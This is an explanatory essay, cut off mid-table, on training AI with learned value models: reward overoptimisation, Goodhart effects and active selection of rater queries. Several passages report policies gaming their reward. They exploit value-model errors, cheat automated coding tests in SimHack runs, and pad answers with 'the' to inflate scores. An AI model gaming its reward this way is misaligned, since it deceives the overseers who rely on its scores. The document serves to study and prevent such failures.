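# Active learning of human values during AI training, and whether it can reach questions people cannot judge

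## Training an AI on a learned model of human values and correcting it along the way

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever produced more of it. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-run household, and formulas that look adequate tend to reward the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a second model trained on people's judgements. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people define the objective and keep refining it, whereas an engineer would otherwise have to specify it in advance.

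The second model is the *value model*, a learned function that scores outputs or outcomes by how much people would want them. Developers of language models usually call it a reward model. It scores the outputs of the *policy*, the model in training, and is itself trained on the judgements of people called *raters*. Its scores approximate the *true reward*, which nobody can measure directly outside the laboratory. In experiments, the true reward is the verdict of a designated expert or a larger model, or the points in a game.

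A value model fitted only once, to outputs collected before training began, soon has to score outputs unlike any that raters have seen. Training the policy hard enough against it leads to *overoptimisation*, where the value model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. One proposed remedy is to keep asking people questions during training, choosing those whose answers would correct the value model most.

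### From choices to scores

The usual raw material is a comparison: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

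$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Suppose one answer scores 2.3 and another 1.3. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that raters will pick the first answer about 73% of the time. If the difference were 0, it would predict an even split, and if it were 3, it would predict that raters pick the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would predict the same choices as 2.3 and 1.3. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick that answer over one with a lower score, but the answer may still be bad.

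Fitting the value model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's pick. If the model gave one option a 73% chance and the rater picked it, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picked the other option, the penalty is 1.31, and training changes the two scores more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats such labels as samples from the preferences of a whole population. The formula does not show whether a 73% prediction reflects one rater who wavers or a public of whom 27% firmly disagree.

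With the scores in hand, a developer trains the policy to earn high ones without straying too far from where it started. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence for language models: fine-tune the model on example answers, collect comparisons, fit the value model, then tune the policy against it. The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

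where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting version. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that start, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

The exponential magnifies small differences in score. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.5, the value model treats this as a mild preference, with a 62% chance that the higher-scoring answer is chosen. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained policy produces that answer about 148 times as often as the other. If the value model ranked the two in the wrong order, even by this small margin, the policy will strongly favour the worse answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*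 makes the general point that errors that look minor when fitting the scores can grow large when optimising against them.

Some developers don't train a separate value model. They use the same equation to write the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimisation, dates from 2023. The scores are implicit in the policy, but developers still have to choose which comparisons to collect.

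### The loop

The proposal to correct the value model during training comes to five steps:

1. Optimise the policy against the current value model for a while.
2. Sample outputs from the policy as it now is, and find those on which the value model is most in doubt.
3. Ask raters about them, most often by showing two and asking which is better.
4. Refit the value model with the new answers included.
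5. Carry on optimising.

Each question put to a rater is a *query*, and letting the learner choose its own queries is *active learning*. The uncertainty worth looking for in step 2 is the kind that more data would remove. When people really disagree about a question, asking a thousand of them will only confirm the disagreement.

This loop relies on two assumptions, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that collecting answers throughout training helps, because the value model is then trained on what the policy currently produces. The second is that selecting the queries works better than drawing them at random.

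### Noticing that the data fit more than one concept

Much of the early thinking about the loop came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group focused on AI systems far more capable than people. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a system that learns from labelled examples how to rate possible outcomes, then acts to bring about the best. Suppose the examples show happy people rated high and people suffering pointlessly rated low. The simplest rule that fits is that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a powerful system following that rule might fill the world with animatronic dolls. Nobody had thought to include an example of a smiling doll rated low, because people find it too obvious to mention.

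Adding the doll to the examples helps only with dolls, but the problem is general. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that an optimiser will often push any variable missing from its objective to an extreme value, and people may care about one of those variables. Soares therefore wanted a system that could identify for itself the dimensions its examples leave ambiguous and ask its operators about them. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists this as an open problem and suggests queries that resemble the earlier training examples but differ along the ambiguous dimension.

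Soares also saw that such a system could ask about unimportant ambiguities first. It might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and not ask whether the happy figures need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest. The training data don't settle any of these questions, and recognizing which one is important takes some knowledge of people. Soares suggested studying how humans learn concepts from few examples, or having the system model its operators and work out which ambiguities they would care about.

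The usual example in these papers is a story, probably false, about a neural network that an army trained to spot tanks in photographs. The network performed very well, but then somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks and those without were taken on days with different weather, and it had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, finds that they contradict one another, and traces the likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Accounts by MIRI's researchers also differ on whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine. The story still works as a thought experiment because the photographs fit two concepts, "tank" and "weather", and nothing in them shows which one the army meant.

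Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, called this an inductive ambiguity and pointed out that ordinary active learning might not resolve it. Brightness is the simpler concept, so the network learns it first. When asked for its most informative queries, it might generate fields of random pixels at middling brightness, which would help it locate the boundary between bright and dark pictures but not show it that brightness is the wrong concept. The baffled user would label them all "not a tank", and the network would conclude that only very sunny pictures count as tanks.

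Yudkowsky wanted a learner that notices when more than one simple concept would separate the data. One of his suggestions was to block the concept already learned and see whether training finds a different one that works equally well. Another was to generate random instances of the learned concept and check whether anything still distinguishes them from the real positive examples. He offered these as possible approaches, without specifying an algorithm.

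In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues connected the problem to existing work in machine learning in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An active learner can keep a set of hypotheses that have all done well on the data so far, and query a person only when they disagree about a new case. For example, if the tank classifier's training data showed American tanks only under cloud, it might keep two hypotheses: "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness". These conflict when it sees an American tank in sunshine, so a person supplies the label, which rules out one of them.

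MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework that treats this problem as a game. A fixed true model gives the correct probability for every input. On each round, the learner either states a probability or declares the case ambiguous and sees a label. It loses the whole game if a stated probability is off by more than a set tolerance. To win, it must avoid such an error while declaring ambiguity only a limited number of times. Algorithms exist that win with high probability when the hypotheses form a small finite set or are linear with few dimensions.

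Efficient methods were known only for simple hypothesis classes, and the guarantee holds only if the correct hypothesis is in the set. Neither restriction suits human values. If every hypothesis in the set shares a mistake, they all agree, and the learner proceeds with confidence. Taylor and colleagues also noted that the data can depend on the system's own behaviour. For example, once the Soviets learn of the classifier, they may start disguising their tanks, and the new pictures will no longer resemble the old. Training a policy against a value model always has this problem, because each round of optimisation changes the outputs that the value model must score next.

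### The first large working version

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method of learning from comparisons to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The early demonstrations were small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the approach to deep neural networks. Such networks need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so people could not supply the reward directly. A value model supplied it instead, and raters saw less than 1% of what the policy did.

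Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, called a tie, or said that they could not tell. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The policy acted and trained on the predicted reward while, in parallel, the program sent pairs of clips to the raters and the value model trained on their answers. The researchers fitted the value model with the Bradley-Terry formula, but assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes however large the difference between two clips. Under that assumption, when two clips' scores differ by 1, the rater is predicted to choose the higher-scoring clip 71% of the time, instead of the 73% that the unmodified formula gives.

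To choose queries, they trained an *ensemble* of value models, usually three, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had every model predict the rater's choice, and sent the rater the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This roughly follows Taylor and colleagues' idea, with three networks standing in for the set of plausible hypotheses. The program asked most often at the start and gradually less often after that. In the Atari games, it trained the value model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers kept their influence.

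On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat training on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the policy trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, from 900 comparisons that the researchers gave themselves in under an hour.

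The team then removed parts of the system one at a time and found that choosing queries by disagreement did not reliably help. The researchers called their rule "a crude approximation" and reported that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They thought a better rule would estimate how useful each answer would be to the learner, and left that to later work.

The timing of the comparisons mattered far more. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the value model captured only part of the real reward, and the policy exploited the difference. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept repeating the same moves in endless volleys. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

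The human results come from single runs. The tests that removed components used a simulated rater, a program that always chose the clip with more real reward, so they are weak evidence about selecting queries for people, who tire and make mistakes. Training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, compared with about $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage, and the team saw diminishing returns in cutting labelling costs further.

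Later work on language models often stopped collecting feedback in rounds, the part of the method that had mattered most. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), early studies typically used a fixed set of comparisons. That worked well, but the quality of the data and of the starting policy limited the results, and researchers went back to collecting feedback in rounds.

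### Judging the loop

To compare methods across tasks one needs a common scale. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced one for experiments in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger model learns from its labels. They called it the *performance gap recovered*, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as a fraction, which in general terms is

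$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}.$$

In those experiments, the baseline is the small model's own performance, and the ceiling is the larger model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the baseline is 40, the ceiling is 80 and the result is 60, the method has closed 20 of the 40 points between them, or 50%. This percentage doesn't show how large the gap was, since going from 78 to 79 under a ceiling of 80 also counts as 50%. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct answers, and Burns and colleagues note that there would be none for tasks humans cannot evaluate.

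A fairly ordinary experiment can therefore test whether the loop saves human effort on matters people can judge. In Pong, for example, anyone can see who won a point, and a researcher can count how many comparisons each method needs to reach the same score.

A good result on Pong does not show whether the loop helps on matters people cannot judge. Taylor and colleagues treat that as a separate research problem. Their example is a system that writes novels, which can plagiarise more easily than a reader can catch it. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that delivers a million lines of intricate code, which its user must approve as safe to run. Soares worried about a system that searches for persuasive moral arguments and then asks its operator whether one of them is valid. If the argument is bad but persuasive enough, asking about it convinces the operator and makes the answer worthless.

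In all three cases, the value model may be uncertain where it should be, and a person may answer promptly, but the answer may still be poor. Raters in the 2017 experiments could at least decline to judge a pair by choosing "can't tell". The program then left that pair out of its data, so the value model learned nothing from it, and the same disagreement could lead the program to keep selecting similar pairs.

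## Why optimisation exposes errors in the value model

Before training a policy, developers usually test the value model on comparisons they kept out of its training data. This test measures how well the model predicts choices between outputs of the starting policy. Once optimisation begins, the model must also score unfamiliar outputs, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Optimisation also favours outputs whose scores are too high, since an output can earn a high score by being good or by being overrated.

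### Selecting for error

Search picks out overrated outputs even when the kind of output stays the same. Suppose each output's score is the sum of its true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value model then does not overrate or underrate outputs on average, and it ranks two random outputs correctly 75% of the time.

The simplest way to optimise against a value model is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With ten outputs, the winner scores about 2.2 on average. True reward and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for about 1.1 of the winner's score. With 1,000 outputs, the winner scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error. The errors still average zero across all 1,000 outputs, but selecting the highest score favours outputs with large positive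 errors. Selecting by true reward instead would give an output with a true reward of about 3.2, compared with 2.3 for the winner.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. Write $V$ for true reward and $X$ for error, both normal with mean zero. Then an output with score $s$ has an expected true reward of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

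Halving the standard deviation of the errors raises the genuine share of the score from 50% to 80%. Under this rule, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so more search keeps helping, though expected true reward rises by less than the score. Independent normal error therefore explains why results disappoint, but not why overoptimisation occurs.

Some errors in a value model do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds the same constant to every score. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so best-of-n picks the same output as before. True reward falls only if the errors are larger or more common among the outputs that search tends to select.

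### When a few errors are enormous

One way for that to happen is through *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values are rare but far more common than a normal distribution would allow. Formally, the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out the consequences. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

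When true reward and error are both normally distributed, an output with a very high score usually has fairly high true reward and fairly high error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error on an otherwise ordinary output. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the expected true reward of outputs above it falls back to the average for all outputs, leaving no gain from the search.

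In one simulation, error accounted for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so the value model was mostly right. With normally distributed error, true reward kept increasing as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 65,536. With moderately heavy-tailed error, it peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases and then declined. A test on a few hundred ordinary outputs would give little warning of this decline, because it would probably contain none of the extreme errors.

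Real value models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that their scores looked close to normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random text. Another of their theorems covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of true reward. In that case, if true reward has no upper limit, loosening the restraint on the policy raises true reward without limit. Yet true reward does fall in experiments. They think the most likely reason is that error and true reward are not independent.

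They give an example in which optimisation fails solely because the errors depend on the true reward. True reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have standard deviation 2 for middling outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. They are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. An output that scores 10 either has a true reward of 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean, or is a middling output with an error of at least 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. The second case is far more common, so a hard enough search returns middling outputs.

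### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Real raters would have cost too much, so a value model with 6 billion parameters took their place, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers trained smaller value models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and optimised GPT-3 policies against them. They plotted the gain in true reward, $R$, against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results:

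$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects the benefit of optimising, and $\beta$ reflects the damage that builds up with distance. Each method has its own pair of constants, fitted to the data.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With ten candidates, the KL is 1.4 and its square root, $d$, is 1.2. With 1,000 candidates, they are 5.9 and 2.4. The square root is a convenient scale because the winner's score in the normal example grows roughly in proportion to it.

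The slope of the best-of-$n$ curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the policy does worse than it did before optimisation. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at $d = 2$, or about 150 candidates, with a gain of 1. Setting the slope to zero for reinforcement learning gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

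Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They attribute the downturn mainly to outputs outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the value model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

Larger value models had a smaller $\beta$, so true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, below which value models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons changed nothing, whereas four times as many distinct comparisons made a substantial difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

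Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. The curves also leave out rater mistakes, because the experiment defined the 6-billion-parameter judge's scores as correct. Human labels would add a further gap between what raters choose and what people want.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits it and similar methods well.

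### When true reward starts to fall

Work since 2025 has looked more closely at which errors cause overoptimisation and how soon. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces it mainly to errors in scoring the best outputs. The exponential weighting described earlier shows why. Suppose the starting policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, here the KL penalty coefficient, is 0.1. After training, the KL divergence is only 1.3, but the top tenth of outputs already makes up 63% of what the policy produces and the bottom half less than 1%, so errors in scoring poor outputs hardly matter.

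The value models they studied were weakest at comparing good answers, where accuracy mattered most. These models used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The initial rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on 66% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40% of pairs of good ones, with ties counted as wrong. Rewriting the rubrics to separate good answers from excellent ones raised agreement on the good pairs to as much as 49%, and policies trained on the rewritten rubrics went much longer before their performance declined.

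In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker judge to apply the rubrics, and had a stronger judge grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A fixed bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores equally, so it can't explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose.

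*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) also reports overoptimisation within a few hundred steps in policies trained against a weak judge. Its onset varied from run to run, and the damage was hard to reverse.

The largest set of runs comes from programming tasks, where automated tests supply the reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs with exploitable loopholes and noted the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated. Policies that cheated more at the start did not reliably reach that point sooner. The learning rate, the order of the tasks, the number of answers sampled per task and chance all affected the timing. Estimating a training recipe's typical onset from five real runs of that recipe gave an average error of about 24%, compared with 11% for a simulator they fitted to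 ten runs of a smaller model.

A rise followed by a fall is only one possible result of optimising against an imperfect value model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other patterns that researchers have derived for best-of-$n$ and related methods, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. A developer therefore cannot infer a safe stopping point from someone else's curve, or even from an earlier run of their own.

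### Why the labels cannot all come first

The most useful labels would correct the value model on outputs that it overrates and that the policy is about to favour. Developers have few such outputs to label before optimisation begins. In the normal example, a developer who labelled 10,000 random outputs would find about six that score as high as the typical best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further and reach outputs that the starting policy would almost never produce. Which outputs are overrated also depends on the particular value model, so developers can't identify them until they have fitted the model and run a search for outputs that it scores highly.

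If a stronger model exists, developers can use its good outputs to train the value model. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such outputs to the training data of an ordinary value model and found that this did not help it guide the policy. They note that other groups have succeeded with up to 20 million.

Simply collecting more comparisons beforehand brings steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a fixed set of $M$ comparisons can support. In their model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs and reveal nothing about any others, so a policy can at best find the best of those $2M$. With normally distributed rewards, that maximum grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The gain also cannot grow faster than the square root of $K$, the KL divergence from the starting policy. Together these limits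 give

$$\text{gain in true reward} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}.$$

Once the KL divergence $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to use. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Their proof assumes the developer picks the pairs without information about the rewards, so the limit does not apply to a loop that chooses pairs as it learns.

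Gao and colleagues used their own curve to estimate what such a loop could gain. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and refits the value model on fresh labels before each one. If every stage follows the reinforcement-learning curve from its beginning, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

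The last term is the benefit of refitting. It grows with the distance covered, but each extra stage adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add across stages. Later experiments on repeated refitting tested this idea.

### Restraining the policy instead

Instead of collecting new labels, developers can keep the policy close to outputs where the old labels apply. The KL penalty in the standard training objective is meant to do this. It requires no rater time, and it works even if nobody knows which outputs the value model overrates.

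The penalty also restrains good changes, not just bad ones. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, true reward at a given distance from the starting policy stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can stop a policy before true reward declines from its peak, but it cannot raise that peak as a better value model can.

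When errors are heavy-tailed, keeping a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy very small guarantees little. Suppose the value model scores one in a billion of the starting policy's outputs more than 1,000 too high. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more at a KL divergence of only 0.15, about a tenth of that from choosing the best of ten outputs. The other 99% of its outputs are no better than before. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, adding 10 to the average error would take a KL divergence of 50.

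Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced a failure of this kind by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a small language model's reward. Training adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target, but the policy still filled its answers with "the", and its score passed a billion. Capping the reward would prevent this, but it would also erase real differences above the cap. They give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

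The developer also has to decide how strong the penalty should be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a procedure for finding the point where true reward peaks in best-of-$n$ and similar methods, but the procedure needs true-reward scores for a sample of outputs. A developer who limits optimisation therefore still needs some trustworthy judgements of high-scoring outputs to know how much optimisation is safe.

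## Finding where the value model is unsure and choosing what to ask

Raters can judge only a small fraction of what a policy produces. To decide what to show them, a developer needs a measure of the value model's uncertainty and a *selection rule*, a formula that ranks possible queries by how useful the raters' answers are likely to be. A single value model's prediction is a poor measure of this uncertainty. If the model predicts a 50% chance that raters will pick the first of two responses, its training data may have included thousands of similar comparisons on which people split evenly, or no similar comparisons.

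### Measuring uncertainty

The usual method is to train an ensemble of value models, each starting from different random weights, as in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments. Where the comparisons determine the answer to a question, the models end up agreeing. Elsewhere their predictions differ because they depend on the starting weights, and the size of the difference serves as an estimate of reducible uncertainty.

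Training five large models takes about five times as much compute as training one, so developers look for ways to let the models share most of the network. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, tested several. The ensemble that needs the least compute uses a pretrained language model to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trains 20 small output networks, or heads, to compute scores from it. A penalty keeps each head near its own random starting weights so the heads don't all converge on the same function. Another version uses more compute to train eight sets of adapters, which are small additions to the language model's layers, so that each member can also change how it represents the text. Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off random parts of the embedding 20 times and compares the resulting scores.

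A Bayesian linear head computes the score as a weighted sum of the embedding $z$. It estimates the uncertainty without an ensemble, as $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where the matrix $H$ records the directions in which past comparisons differed. Uncertainty is high when an embedding points in a direction that few comparisons have covered. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tested, $H$ depends on which pairs raters saw but not on which answer they picked. A choice that contradicts the value model therefore reduces the measured uncertainty by the same amount as one that confirms it.

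Comparing the members' raw scores can mislead, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between a member's scores. One member can score every answer 100 points higher than another and still predict the same choices. *RewardUQ* handles this with a penalty that pulls all scores towards zero, a step its researchers think others often overlook. Comparing the members' predicted choices instead also avoids the problem.

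Another approach tracks uncertainty about a few parameters and updates it after every answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call theirs Preference EKF. They train a small value model briefly on eight comparisons, record how its weights move, and find the 200 directions that capture most of the movement. They then describe their knowledge of the right weights by a normal distribution over positions along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a tool that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, updates the distribution after each query:

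$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + K\,(y - \hat{y}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the distribution, $y$ is 1 if the rater picked the first option and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first option. The gain $K$ sets how far each answer moves the estimate. It is larger when the distribution is wide and when $\hat{y}$ is close to 0.5.

Drawing 100 value models from this distribution takes little computation, whereas an ensemble of 100 would need 100 rounds of training. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, Preference EKF took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth as long as a five-member ensemble. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for value models the size of language models. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent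 a case like the tank classifier's, where two quite different concepts fit the data and nothing between them does.

When a value model is a language model prompted to act as a judge, a developer can have it grade the same output several times and use the variation as a sign of uncertainty, with no extra training. Grades of 3, 9, 4 and 8 out of 10 suggest more uncertainty than four 7s. However, all the grades come from the same weights, so the variation measures how much one model's answers differ, not how much other models that fit the same data would disagree. Vague instructions or a high sampling temperature can produce variation that no number of new labels would remove, and a judge with a consistent bias can give the same wrong grade every time.

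### The effect of the starting model

*RewardUQ* trained value models on a set of about 62,000 comparisons, repeated the training on two other sets of 77,000 and 273,000, and tested the models on a standard benchmark. Each method gave a range of plausible scores for every answer, and a prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two answers did not overlap. *RewardUQ* then ranked the methods by a formula that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

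The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but it trailed the ensemble of heads after training on the 62,000 comparisons. Model size and starting point mattered more than the method. Some runs began from a general language model and others from a version already tuned on about 26 million comparisons. Methods that leave the embedding fixed gained most from the tuned version, probably because a small head cannot recover distinctions the embedding leaves out. Methods that retrain more of the network did better when they started from a general model. Most earlier studies had used general models, so their uncertainty estimates were probably worse than they needed to be.

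Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, the rate of confident correct predictions rose faster than the rate of confident errors fell.

The overlap test can also flag a pair of answers as uncertain when the ensemble members agree on which is better. Suppose one member scores the answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 3 and 2. Both score the first answer 1 point higher, but the ranges overlap because the second member gives lower scores overall. A developer who queried such pairs would spend raters' time on comparisons where the members already agree. The study did not train policies against any of these value models, so its results may not hold for the unfamiliar outputs that optimisation produces.

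### Uncertainty that an answer can remove

Suppose the four members of an ensemble each predict the probability that a rater will pick the first of two answers. For pair A, all four give 0.5. For pair B, they give 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Both pairs average 0.5, so a developer who looked only at the average would think them equally uncertain.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits. For a choice with probability $p$, it is

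$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1. The entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{noise}},$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of member $k$, $K$ is the number of members and $\bar{p}$ is their average. For pair A, every member on its own predicts an even split, so the noise is 1 bit and the reducible part is 0. For pair B, the noise is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits that an answer should remove on average.

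Before the query, the two members that give the first answer in pair B a probability of 0.9 hold half the total weight. By Bayes' rule, their share rises to 90% if the rater picks that answer and falls to 10% if the rater picks the other. For pair A, every member gave the two answers equal probability, so the rater's choice doesn't change any weights.

The calculation assumes that each member's own prediction is sensible. Four members that have learned from hundreds of evenly split comparisons will all predict 0.5, but four members that have learned almost nothing may also predict 0.5 because they still score every answer about the same. The formula gives zero reducible uncertainty in both cases, although labels would help a lot in the second.

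### Rules for ranking queries

*Predictive entropy* ranks queries by $H(\bar{p})$, the entropy of the average prediction. This is highest when the average is closest to 50%, so the ranking does not distinguish pair A from pair B, and raters keep getting questions on which people are evenly split. *Information gain* ranks queries by the reducible part alone. A third rule, the *variance of the choice probability*, ranks them by $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar{p})^2$ and is close to the rule that Christiano and colleagues used. The table applies all three rules to pairs A and B and two more pairs.

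| Pair | Members' predictions | Predictive entropy (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.59, 0.59, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
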